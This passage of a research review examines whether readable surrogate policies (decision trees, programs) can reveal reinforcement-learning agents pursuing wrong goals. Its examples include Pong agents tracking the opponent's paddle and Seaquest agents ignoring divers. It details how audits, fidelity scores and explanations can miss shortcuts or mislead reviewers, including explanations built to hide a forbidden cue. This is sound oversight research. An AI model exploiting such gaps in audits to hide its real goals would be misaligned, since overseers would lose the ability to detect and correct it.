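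In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, and the manual says to rescue as many divers as possible. According to Kohler and colleagues, the game rewards killing enemies and gives nothing for saving a diver. They noticed that the most important features in INTERPRETER's programs for Seaquest and Kangaroo did not include the divers or the joey. They then watched the agents play and confirmed that the agents fought sharks and monkeys instead. The Seaquest program saved at least one diver in 18.6% of runs. A one-line edit raised this to 98.5%.

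The Seaquest program mentions a diver in two of its tests, but only to compare the diver's height with a shark's. An auditor who searched for the word "diver" would have found it and might have looked no further. Auditors have to work out how the agent uses a feature, as with the opponent's paddle in Pong.

In DistShift, Kangaroo and Seaquest, the warning sign was that the policy did not properly account for something important. An auditor can check for this fairly easily by first listing what a good policy must respond to. However, a small tree may leave out a feature simply because it has no room for it, so a missing feature is weaker evidence when the tree is a copy of a network than when the tree is the agent, as in DistShift.

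In Kangaroo and Seaquest, the audit results also depended on the source of the intended goal, which the researchers took from the games' documentation. If they had used the score instead, as most people do when they use these games as benchmarks, they would have approved both agents.

### Readings that found nothing wrong

Delfosse and colleagues also published a decision path from Skiing, a game in which the player has to pass between pairs of flags. The agent steers right because the horizontal distance between it and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. The researchers concluded that it chose the correct action for the right reasons. It had already received a good deal of human help, including extra rewards for heading between the flags and for speed. An earlier agent, rewarded only for staying near both flags, had learned to stop between them. The researchers used modified environments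 only for Pong, so they did not check their interpretation of the Skiing agent this way.

Marton and colleagues give a similar example from a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. Their tree accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving, and the car's position mostly determines how hard. This is a sensible way to gain speed, and nothing in the tree looks wrong.

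Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize in a crop simulator. The rule applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The resulting program chose exactly the same actions, and an outside expert from the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research confirmed that the features it used made agronomic sense. But the rule came from a person, so this was not an audit of a trained agent.

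The fertilizer program shows how a false alarm could arise. It expresses a simple schedule of three dates as tests such as whether nitrogen minus the crop's biomass is below −930.64. Someone who didn't know the schedule could easily mistake that test for a shortcut.

These readings found no wrong goal, but none can be counted as correct, because nobody looked for one in the same policies by other means.

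### How much the cases prove

Pong is the only case in which reading a policy exposed a wrong goal that nobody had suspected. That is a success because agents had played the game for years and it is among the simplest in the Atari collection. In the other cases, the researchers worked with a level built to reveal the fault or with a goal printed in a manual.

All of these games have goals that anyone can state in a sentence. The people who read the policies had developed the methods that produced them and knew the games well. Nobody gave a reader a mixture of sound and faulty agents without saying which were which.

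Two successes are very weak evidence of how many wrong goals such readings would catch. Even if Pong and DistShift had been blind trials, the results could not rule out a detection rate of about 22% with the usual 95% confidence, because a method with that rate would succeed twice in a row about one time in 20 (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). The actual evidence is weaker still, because researchers are more likely to publish a reading that reveals something than one that doesn't.

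There are some signs that readings miss faults. Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine games and reported a wrong goal in one. Blüml and colleagues later ran SCoBots with decision trees in modified versions of 15 games. The trees lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of those games, so they may have lost more in up to six. Incompetence may explain some of these losses. But if any came from a wrong goal, the evidence was in a tree that a person could have read.

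More recent work on readable policies mostly doesn't look for wrong goals. Ringer and Tokic judge their trees by reward and number of leaves, and leave studies with human readers to future work. One of their pruning methods removes the least-visited branches as long as the reward in the original environment holds up, and a shortcut that works in that environment would pass this test. The 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues uses running time and memory as stand-ins for interpretability, because studies with people are expensive. Nobody has yet counted how many wrong goals readers miss or how many sound agents they wrongly flag.

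## Does the readable policy describe the agent that will be released?

The trees that exposed the faults in Pong and DistShift were the policies choosing the agents' actions. Most developers will want to release a neural network, which usually performs better, and have the auditor read a surrogate. Researchers can easily measure how often the surrogate and the network choose the same action. A search for wrong goals also requires that they respond to the same cues, which is much harder to establish.

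### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of a stated set of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. If N(s) is the network's action in state s and T(s) is the tree's, then over n states

fidelity = (number of states with T(s) = N(s)) / n.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) makes the same distinction between fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity measures agreement with the black box's output, whether or not that output is right. Exact matches are rare when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push, so researchers often use the average squared difference between the agent's action and the readable policy's. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for copying such agents into rules, uses this measure.

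A fidelity score means little without the set of states on which it was measured. The same tree's fidelity can differ between states the network visits, states the tree reaches when it acts, and states in a modified environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* describes a 2026 experiment in which a tree copied a network that balances a pole on a cart. On recorded states, the tree's pushes closely matched the network's. When the tree controlled the cart itself, it switched rapidly between a few force levels and the pole rocked between two angles, whereas the network had held it nearly upright. An auditor could easily mistake the tree's jerky control for the network's own behavior.

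Fidelity is also an average. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that an explanation with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody knows in advance which 10%. Over 1,000 steps, 99% fidelity leaves ten disagreements. These might be scattered and harmless, or they might all occur in the one situation where the agent does something nobody intended. Ideally, a release check would show worst-case agreement, meaning T(s) = N(s) in every state that can occur, but an average cannot establish this.

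Even high average agreement may be weak evidence about this particular agent. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three classifiers, none copied from another, that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The best one agrees with the middle one on at least 70% of cases and with the worst on at most 60%, because the middle one is right more often. The paper's remedy is to train a second teacher independently, fit a student to it in the same way, and check how well that student agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees about as well as the original teacher's own student does, the agreement shows only that competent models act alike. An auditor could run the same control with a second agent trained from another seed.

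### A good score is not a good copy

Return is easier to measure than fidelity, but a copy that scores as well as the original may not be faithful to it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to keep a simulated power grid running by switching its connections, with 219 actions to choose from, and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to its behaviour. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Over 100 fresh runs, it earned a higher average reward than the network (5,584 against 4,530) and kept the grid going for the full three weeks more often (59 runs against 37).

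They also fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. It matched the network in only 63.3% of test states, about 15 points less often than the single tree, but earned almost exactly the same reward (5,581). Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree and the forest earned more than the network because the network was only partly trained and still chose its actions partly at random, while the tree and the forest always used their top prediction.

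The tree's action was among the network's three most likely choices in 99.9% of the test states. This is informative with 219 actions, but the measure is lenient. In a game with three moves, any tree would score 100%. The network also relied heavily on two actions, so a tree could often match it without having learned much about when the network chooses others.

The opposite combination, high fidelity and poor performance, also occurs. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear formulas to networks that predict quantities such as medical costs. One formula for medical costs reproduced 92% of the variation in its network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear formula fitted directly to the data explained 78%. In language models, too, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025)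 found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

### How much copying loses

A large drop in return proves that a copy behaves differently from its original. Marton and colleagues, who developed SYMPOL to avoid copying, measured such drops on five control tasks. They trained a network, copied it into decision trees with a simplified form of VIPER, and compared these with trees that SYMPOL had trained directly.

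| Task | Network | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |

These scores are from the final test. The network scored higher in earlier validation runs, with 256 on LunarLander and −169 on Pendulum, so the gap between it and the copies is even wider by those figures. An auditor who read the depth-5 LunarLander tree would be reading the rules of a far worse pilot than the one due for release. Larger trees didn't solve the problem. The depth-8 copies had 292 nodes on average, nearly five times as many as the depth-5 copies, and still scored −150. Full VIPER, which gives important states more weight, did no better than the simplified form.

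Marton and colleagues summarise the loss with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. The average d between the model they trained and the tree a person would read was 3.4 for the depth-5 copies, 2.5 for the depth-8 copies and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

Pendulum, with a d of 13.1, raises the depth-5 average, which is about 1.0 without it. SYMPOL's average is near zero partly because a d of −1.0 on MountainCar cancels positive values on LunarLander and Pendulum. But SYMPOL trains and runs the same tree, so its differences can only reflect which runs the researchers compared. The conclusion that copying can lose a great deal is sound, though it rests mainly on two of the five tasks.

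How well copying works depends on the task. In MiniGrid's DistShift level, the copied trees scored as well as the network. In the 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues, the small policies almost always matched their networks on simple control tasks, but on average fell well short on simulated robots and on Atari games played from object lists.

A tree's small size can't be the only reason it fails to imitate a network, because Stanton and colleagues found large gaps even when the student had the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle have matched it exactly. With enough examples, the student of a small network that recognises handwritten digits agreed with its teacher's predictions over 99% of the time, but the student of a larger image classifier agreed far less often. Stanton and colleagues distinguish two causes. The fitting procedure may fail to find a good match even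 on the examples it has, or the examples may not distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. They call the second an identifiability problem, and auditors have the most reason to worry about it.

The way the examples are collected can cause a further loss. Many agents choose at random among likely actions during training but always take the likeliest one after release. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, combined rules from eight agents trained on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part arm. The combined policy scored −443 when the rules recorded the agents' random training choices and −142 when they recorded each agent's top choice. Dmitruka and Freivalds also recorded random choices, three for each state, so they trained their tree on contradictory examples. An auditor should copy an agent in the mode it will use after release.

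### The right action from the wrong cue

Even a surrogate that copies the agent with 99% fidelity can misrepresent the agent's goal, because two cues that occur together in training predict the same actions.

In an invented example, a network plays Pong by following the ball. An auditor records 1,000 ordinary states, half where the network moves up and half where it moves down, and fits a tree that predicts the action from a list of object positions. The opponent's paddle nearly always sits level with the ball, so its position predicts the action in 990 states. The ball's true position would predict every action, but the ball flickers, and the list gives a wrong position for it in 20 states. The network can still follow the ball in those states because it sees several frames, so the recorded ball position predicts the action in only 980.

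Splitting on the opponent's paddle misclassifies 10 states and splitting on the ball misclassifies 20, so CART chooses the paddle. The resulting tree is "if the opponent's paddle is above yours, move up; otherwise, move down", and its fidelity is 99%. The auditor knows that a good player should follow the ball, and so reports a shortcut that the network doesn't have.

Adding a second test, on the ball's recorded position, would not correct this. In the 500 states where the paddle test gives "up", the network moves up in 495 and down in 5. The ball's recorded position indicates "down" in 15 of these states, which are the 5 where the network moves down and 10 where the record is wrong. Because the network moves up in 10 of those 15, the leaf would still be "up", and the ball test would never change the tree's action.

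DAgger doesn't help much either. The student may reach new positions, but the opponent's paddle follows the ball there too.

Suppose instead that the network follows the opponent's paddle, and that the object list loses track of that paddle more often than of the ball. The ball's recorded position predicts the action in 990 states and the paddle's in 980. CART therefore chooses the ball, and the tree's rule is "move towards the ball". Fidelity is again 99%, and the auditor approves an agent that will fail as soon as an opponent moves differently. Removing the opponent from the tree's inputs to make the tree easier to read would give the same misleading result.

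An auditor cannot use fidelity to determine which network they have. A ball-follower and a paddle-follower choose different actions in about 1% of ordinary states, so a tree with 99% fidelity to one has at least 98% fidelity to the other.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved a general version of this. (Osbert Bastani also worked on VIPER.) They consider a model that uses a forbidden cue and an explanation that leaves the cue out. Let L be the error of the best explanation of any kind, where error means one minus fidelity. Let ε be the share of cases in which the best model without the forbidden cue differs from the original. Let δ be the extra error from keeping the explanation of that clean model free of the cue as well. Then an innocent-looking explanation exists with an error of at most

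L + 2ε + δ.

ε counts twice because the argument goes from the original model to the clean one and back. If L and ε are both 0.01 and δ is zero, some tree with no reference to the opponent's paddle has a fidelity of at least 97%. An explanation can also mislead in this way with perfect fidelity.

To test the effect on people, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and an explanation that instead mentioned acceptable factors such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's own rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people on purpose, but in the Pong example the explanation can mislead without anyone intending it, because CART picks whichever cue best separates the recorded actions.

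Rudin describes what may be a real example of such a false alarm. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could have produced the same scores from those two factors. Rudin argues that the fitted model couldn't distinguish the two possibilities.

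Among trained agents, the power-grid study comes closest to a documented case. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how strongly each policy relied on each input. The network relied mostly on how heavily the power lines were loaded, while the tree relied mostly on which busbar (a shared connection point in a substation) each element was attached to. So the tree reproduced most of the network's choices from different information. An operator who read the tree would wrongly conclude that overloaded lines have little influence on the network's choices. Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge that their measure of reliance is less dependable when inputs correlate. They also recorded only states in which some line was above 85% of its limit, which may have left the tree with less variation in loading to learn from.

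### Separating the cues

Both Pong errors come from fitting and scoring the tree on states where the cues agree. Scores from those states are a poor guide to fidelity in other states. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then approximated it with a linear formula. Fidelity, measured as the share of variation reproduced, was about 0.65 both in that range and among the richest 10%, but fell to 0.289 among the poorest 10%. This example concerns house prices rather than agents, but an auditor could not have known from the 0.65 that fidelity would fall among the poorest and not the richest.

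An auditor can reduce this problem by including states in which the cues are not correlated. In the ball-follower example, suppose the auditor adds m states where the opponent's paddle is frozen. The paddle's position predicts the network's action in only half of these states, while the ball's recorded position still predicts it in 98%. The paddle test then makes 10 + 0.5m errors in total and the ball test makes 20 + 0.02m, so the ball test makes fewer errors once m reaches 21. Adding 21 frozen-paddle states to the original 1,000 would be enough for CART to describe this network correctly.

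To collect those states, though, someone has to suspect the opponent's paddle and then build a modified environment. Anyone with that environment can run the network in it and see whether it still plays well, without the tree. The tree is useful for choosing which cue to separate.

This makes a false alarm much easier to catch than a hidden shortcut. If the tree relies on the paddle but the network does not, the auditor can freeze the paddle and see that the network keeps winning. When the tree leaves out a shortcut the network uses, the auditor has no reason to run that test. A suspicious surrogate is therefore a useful lead, but an innocent-looking one is weak evidence that the network is sound. *ORCAID* tests such leads on the agent itself by mirroring a surrogate's rule to a symmetrical situation and forcing the agent to obey it there. An improvement in the agent's score would reveal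 a weakness.

### Checking every state

If the tree and the network agreed in every possible state, the tree would describe exactly what the network does. Checking every state is feasible only in very small worlds. Pong described by six numbers with 100 levels each has 10¹² states, which a program that checks a million per second would get through in about 12 days. Seaquest, with the 54 features that INTERPRETER keeps, would have 10¹⁰⁸ states.

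In practice, a readable policy can instead be compared with the network on a sample of inputs. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) copied the networks that control simulated creatures, which wander a grid and eat grass. Each network has 300 weights, takes 11 numbers as input and chooses one of five moves. One creature's network reduced to a formula that compares the grass to the left, above and to the right with the creature's age, and picks the move belonging to the largest. The formula chose a different move from the network on only 3 of 512 test inputs.

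Even in this tiny world, the 512 inputs were a sample, because each of the 11 numbers in an input can take any value between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the true rate of mismatches could be as high as about 1.7%. Sampling can also miss rare triggers. If a network misbehaved only when three particular numbers were all above 0.9, one random input in 1,000 would trigger the misbehavior, and a sample of 512 would include no such input about 60% of the time.

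Random inputs are especially useful to an auditor because they separate cues that usually occur together, and nobody has to guess which cues matter. Wang and colleagues did this for their creature by drawing each number independently, and an auditor could do the same for any agent that takes a short list of numbers. It is harder for an agent that sees a screen, because random pixels are just noise. Someone would have to draw proper game screens from random object positions, which amounts to building a modified environment. Many random combinations would also never occur in play, and a mismatch between the readable policy and the agent may not matter in those cases.

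### Releasing the readable policy

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should use models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and an imperfect one leaves people with two models to troubleshoot. Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. Three short rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

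This evidence comes mostly from predictions on tables of data whose columns already mean something. For agents, how much performance a readable policy loses depends heavily on the task. SYMPOL's trees lost almost no performance on three of the five control tasks, but they lost nearly 300 points on LunarLander, which few developers would accept. In one MiniGrid level with lava, the tree did better than the network, scoring 0.953 against 0.760. Kohler and colleagues likewise found that more readable policies sometimes score higher, and that no one type of policy gives the best trade-off between readability and performance across tasks. A developer can measure the loss on a given task by training both a tree and a network, which takes little compute in small environments.

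Releasing a tree that was copied from a network also changes what the auditor's findings mean. In the ball-follower example, the rule "follow the opponent's paddle" was a false alarm about the network. If the developer releases the tree, the rule accurately describes the agent, which now has a fault that the network never had. Successful tests of the network in a modified environment would not carry over to the tree.

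The power-grid tree is a practical example of this choice. Its advantages for release are that it outperformed its network and is easy to inspect. But Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based on how the grid is connected may fail when the same layout occurs with different electrical conditions. In one test run, the tree survived to the end but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. They recommend treating the tree as a candidate that still needs hard limits on its actions and a conservative fallback.

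### Similar rules in a retrained agent

A developer who approves one agent will eventually retrain it, and may want to carry the approval over if the new readable policy looks much like the old one. Liu tested an assumption of this kind by training eight CartPole agents that differed only in their random seeds. A program converted each agent's recorded behaviour into rules of the form "in this kind of state, take this action". All eight sets of rules used the same coding, which divides each of the four state variables into four ranges, making 256 kinds of state.

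For the two agents that Liu compared most closely, 58% of the distinct rules appeared in both agents' rule sets. In all 77 cases where both agents had a rule for the same kind of state, the rules gave the same action. Liu then compared the actions the agents would take in 10,000 fresh states, half from each agent's own runs. The agents chose the same action in 51.4% of them, about the 50% expected by chance with two available actions.

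The two measures seem to differ partly because the agents spend their time in different states. In the 5,000 states from one agent's runs, that agent split its choices about evenly, while the other chose the same action 4,994 times. The coding is also coarse, as Liu acknowledges, so two agents can share a rule for a kind of state and still disagree in most states of that kind. A finer coding might bring the two measures closer together.

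Liu's result shows that two sets of rules can look alike while the agents behave very differently. Liu therefore treats auditability as six separate properties, including whether the log is authentic, how many states the rules cover and whether policies act alike, and warns against inferring one from another. The result doesn't show that surrogates are usually unfaithful, because Liu compared agents with each other, not a surrogate with its network. Before applying an old agent's approval to a new one, a developer would have to compare the two agents' actions on the same fresh states, including some in which the suspected cues don't occur together.

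## How much human work does reading a policy take, and how reliable is the reading?

Even when a tree reproduces its agent perfectly, someone still has to read it. Most researchers assume this is easy, and few have measured it. The studies with human readers mostly asked whether a policy seemed clear, so they give little evidence of whether the readers would have noticed a wrong goal.

### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

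Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work through a model's computation by hand. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton gave the term two meanings, which Kohler and colleagues adopted in their 2025 evaluation. A policy is simulatable in the first sense if a person can easily work out which action it takes in a given state, and in the second if a person can easily read all of it.

A person can often trace a single decision in a tree that is too large to understand as a whole, because each decision uses only one path from the top to a leaf. In a tree with 1,800 tests arranged 15 deep, working out one action takes at most 15 comparisons, which a person can do in a few minutes. Reading all 1,800 tests and 1,801 leaves would take five hours at ten seconds per test, and the reader would probably still have no overall picture of what the agent does. In their paper on INTERPRETER, Kohler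 and colleagues criticize VIPER's deeper trees because anyone can list the rules that led to an action, but people can't carry out the computation themselves. Lipton argued that a compact neural network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

Reading one path through a policy can be enough to raise a suspicion, as it was in Pong. To clear an agent, an auditor has to read the whole policy, because the rule that serves a wrong goal may be in a branch they haven't read. Following the agent through a complete run doesn't save work, since 200 steps through the 15-deep tree could take 3,000 comparisons, more than the tree contains.

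The trees that researchers call readable vary greatly in size. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* reports that SYMPOL's trees could have up to 255 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, but averaged 50.5 after clean-up. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the networks that steer a team of simulated drones into trees with about 1,800 tests per drone. The table counts only tests, which make up about half of a tree's nodes.

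| Readable policy | Tests in the whole tree | Most tests for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| INTERPRETER's Pong program | 6 | 6 |
| SYMPOL tree (average) | 25 | 7 |
| Copy of a network, depth 5 (average) | 30 | 5 |
| Copy of a network, depth 8 (average) | 145 | 8 |
| Drone controller, depth 15 | 1,800 | 15 |
| Drone controller, depth 20 | 4,200 | 20 |

From the smallest policy to the largest, the work of following one decision roughly triples, while the work of reading everything grows 700-fold.

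The drone trees are so large because smaller ones matched the networks less well. Fidelity was 91.2% at depth 10, 95.4% at depth 12, 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. Going from depth 15 to depth 20 added about 2,400 tests per drone. Farooq and Iqbal don't expect anyone to read these trees from end to end and treat them as input for a verification program. They suggest that auditors read subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes, found by tracing the paths that lead to likely collisions. That is sensible for a known hazard, but an auditor looking for a wrong goal that nobody has thought of doesn't know which leaves to start from.

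### What pruning recovers

Ringer and Tokic tried to make large trees readable by pruning them. They copied trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, then removed parts in steps. One step merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which doesn't change the policy's behaviour. Their best method also counts how often the tree uses each test while acting, removes a batch of the least-used tests and runs the smaller tree. If the reward drops too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries again, until it finds the tests that must stay.

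On a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the full tree earned 89.8% of the network's reward, and a tree with 32 leaves, which a person could read, earned 78.4%. Scores did not fall steadily as the trees shrank. A tree with 116 leaves earned 52.4% and one with 31 earned 63.9%, but results varied so much between runs that some of this may be noise. On CartPole, the method reduced the tree to six leaves without losing performance.

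Pruning can't help when the large tree is already a poor copy. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the trees with up to 1,024 leaves were too big to read, yet they earned only about 56% and 46% as much reward as the networks they were meant to copy.

Pruning also creates a problem for auditors, because it removes the branches that the tree uses least, and these often cover the unusual states in which a wrong goal would show. This matters less if the developer releases the pruned tree, since the remaining rules then determine how the system behaves. If the tree is a surrogate for a network, pruning discards some of what the auditor wanted to know about the network. Ringer and Tokic record every cut, so an auditor could also read the discarded branches, but would then have to do the work that pruning saved.

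### Measuring readability without readers

Most researchers measure readability by counting nodes or leaves. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues wanted a better measure that would work for any kind of policy. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following a decision, and the policy's size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as plain Python with each operation written out. Otherwise, policies of one type scored almost the same however many parameters they had.

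They applied these measures to the roughly 40,000 policies they had copied from trained networks, and no type of policy was best everywhere. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by run time, but networks could be more readable when measured by size. A small network offered the best balance of readability and reward on LunarLander, while a tree did in Pong. In Seaquest, which has 180 inputs in their version, no policy reached the score they counted as solving the game. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a policy could be, so a developer could use it to roughly estimate early on whether an audit is feasible.

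The measures are consistent with older user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than mathematical formulas. However, the measures can't capture what a rule means. Replacing the ball's height with the opponent's height in one condition of a Pong program leaves its run time the same and changes its size by about a byte, but gives the agent a different goal.

### Evidence from people

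Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, including INTERPRETER's programs and the SCoBots' rules. The practitioners rated how well they could detect the importance of each input, see how the policy used it, and check that the agent chose the correct action for the correct reasons. INTERPRETER scored highest on all three. The last question is close to what an auditor needs to know, but the practitioners were judging their own ability. A person could give the Pong program top marks without noticing that one of its six tests uses the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues describe the study as limited and say that people outside machine learning should also take part.

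A stricter approach is to have people use the policy. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man. In each of four trials, participants saw a game state and worked out which action the tree would choose, which tests whether they can follow one decision. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and, at the end, trust on a five-point scale.

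The study by Qian and colleagues can't show whether participants understand the agent's goal, because the tree's inputs have no meaning. A network compressed each screen into 16 numbers, and a typical test in the tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A participant can compare the numbers correctly every time and learn nothing about the game's ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning and that they tested only one tree in one game.

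Nobody seems to have planted a fault in a decision tree or a program and counted how many readers find it, but some researchers have run similar tests with other kinds of explanation. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people without expertise in AI had to say which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed, with and without altered game images to help them. In *ASQ-IT* (2023), thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the event that made a simulated car switch from normal driving to a different policy, which in one version tried to hit other cars. They used either a tool for querying the car's behaviour or a fixed summary of it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes the same kind of test. None of these participants read the agents' rules,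 so their results are weak evidence about how reliably people read trees.

Other studies suggest that ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. *ACTER* (2024) compared explanations that offer alternative actions with simpler ones that only show which actions caused an outcome. People rated the richer explanations better on every measure, but were not significantly better at identifying and correcting failures with them. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), explanations helped people recognise the strategies of different Pac-Man agents but not choose the right agent for a task. These explanations were not trees either, but a clear tree could also easily raise confidence more than accuracy.

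### What the reader has to bring

*GANterfactual-RL* offers a reason why participants could recognise what the agents were doing and still misjudge whether it suited the task. An aggressive Pac-Man agent can outscore one that survives longer, because it eats the ghosts while they are vulnerable, but people often assume that longer survival means more points. An auditor needs to know the task well enough to avoid such mistakes.

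The auditor also needs to know the intended goal. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach victims. One version of the engineer removes rubble as soon as it finds some, while another explores every room first. In some states both would make the same move, but their decision trees differ. The explorer's decision path consists mostly of tests for unexplored rooms and leaves out rubble in plain view. A reader can tell from this path that the engineer puts exploration first. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the designers wanted a complete survey or the fastest possible rescue, which the tree doesn't show.

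A reader's suspicion matters most when a rule looks sensible, like one that involves the opponent in Pong. To find a problem in such a rule, the reader has to ask whether the feature stands in for something else, and then know or find out what it correlates with. The Pong agent's tree doesn't show that the opponent's paddle follows the ball, because that is a fact about the game.

The researchers who found the published faults already had this knowledge, but an outside auditor would need time to acquire it, and nobody seems to have measured how long that takes.

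### Language models as readers

A language model could take over some of the reading, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 explains an agent's actions. They fitted a decision tree to the engineer's or medic's behaviour. For a given state, they turned the path that applied into text and asked GPT-4 to explain the action. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote explanations from examples of the agent's behaviour, or from only a description of the task.

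The comparison was most informative in states where both versions of the engineer would make the same move. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that the agent wanted to clear rubble and rescue victims, because that was the obvious purpose of the task, and it identified the explorer's strategy in none of 20 cases. With the path, it identified the strategy in 90% of them but named the exact goal in only 35%. A third kind of agent walked a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims, which is close to what an auditor would call a wrong goal. GPT-4 recognised this 80% of the time with the path and almost never without it. All of these agents followed simple hand-written policies. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may do better.

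The same tendency could mislead an auditor who asks a model about a famous game. Kohler and colleagues suspect that a language model's explanations of a game-playing agent's formulas rely more on prior knowledge of the game than on the formulas. Many descriptions of Pong mention hitting the ball, so a model might well say that the agent follows the ball, whatever the program contains. An auditor could check for this by swapping the ball and the opponent in the program and asking again. If the explanation stays the same, it isn't based on the program.

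People are not good at catching these errors. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to predict an agent's next action, first without help and then with an explanation. GPT-4's explanations based on the tree path multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about four compared with no explanation, and by about 18 compared with the bare path written out as text. These figures suggest that reading the raw rules may have been worse than reading nothing. The participants also had to mark false statements in the explanations, but their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false. Some accepted explanations that they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy because the explanations could have fitted another agent. Having a person approve a model's summary without checking it against the tree is therefore a weak safeguard.

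Researchers also use language models as judges. *ORCAID* had six models grade its rules and those of rival methods on 15 questions about explainability. They gave ORCAID's rules higher grades in most tasks, but the paper leaves testing the models' agreement with human judges to future work. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models can predict which policies people find clear.

### Proving properties of a tree

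In formal verification, a program checks that a written property holds in every situation covered by a model of the task, which avoids the limits of a human reader. A program can check a tree more easily than a network because a tree consists of simple comparisons. Bastani and colleagues used formal verification to prove that VIPER's tree for toy Pong never loses. Kohler and colleagues describe a more local check for LunarLander, in which a program searches for any state where the craft is close to the ground and the policy still pushes it downwards. The craft may crash if such a state exists.

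Farooq and Iqbal applied verification to their drones, which move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets. They wrote 18 properties with thresholds, for example that the probability of any collision during a run must be at most 1%. Using the verification program PRISM, they calculated a probability of 0.3% for five drones. The trees met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five about safety. They failed one that required a 50% chance of capturing all three targets within 200 steps, where they reached 43.8%, and another about dividing up roles. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and under four hours for seven. People had to choose the properties and thresholds and design 50 input features, without which the trees matched the networks only 78.2% of the time.

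These results apply to the trees, and extending them to the networks requires further evidence. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if a tree disagrees with its network in a share ε of states, the probability of a bad event over H steps is at most H × ε higher for the network than for the tree. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. So they ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. The trees' results are not strict guarantees either, because the verification replaces some of the drones with statistical approximations of their behaviour.

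The results also assume that the drones start at uniformly random positions on the grid, as in training. Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered or deliberately awkward starts could change the results. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because a shortcut does no harm under training conditions. Their tool can repeat the check with other starting positions, but someone has to specify them.

"Pursues the intended goal" is also hard to express as a property. For Pong, an auditor might require that the action never change when only the opponent's vertical position changes. A program can check this exactly, but the auditor must first suspect that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. A good agent that aims past its opponent would also fail the test. Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries to cover all risks is an open problem.

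Stating the desired outcome and widening the range of conditions may be more useful. For example, the property could be that the agent never loses, and the model of the game could let the opponent do anything the rules permit, including stand still. The program could then find the Pong agent's fault without anyone having imagined an opponent that stands still. But a good agent might also lose to some permitted opponent, and the check would raise a false alarm. A wider range also gives the program many more situations to check, and someone still has to write down how the game works.

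## Can the method handle agents that work from images or in language?

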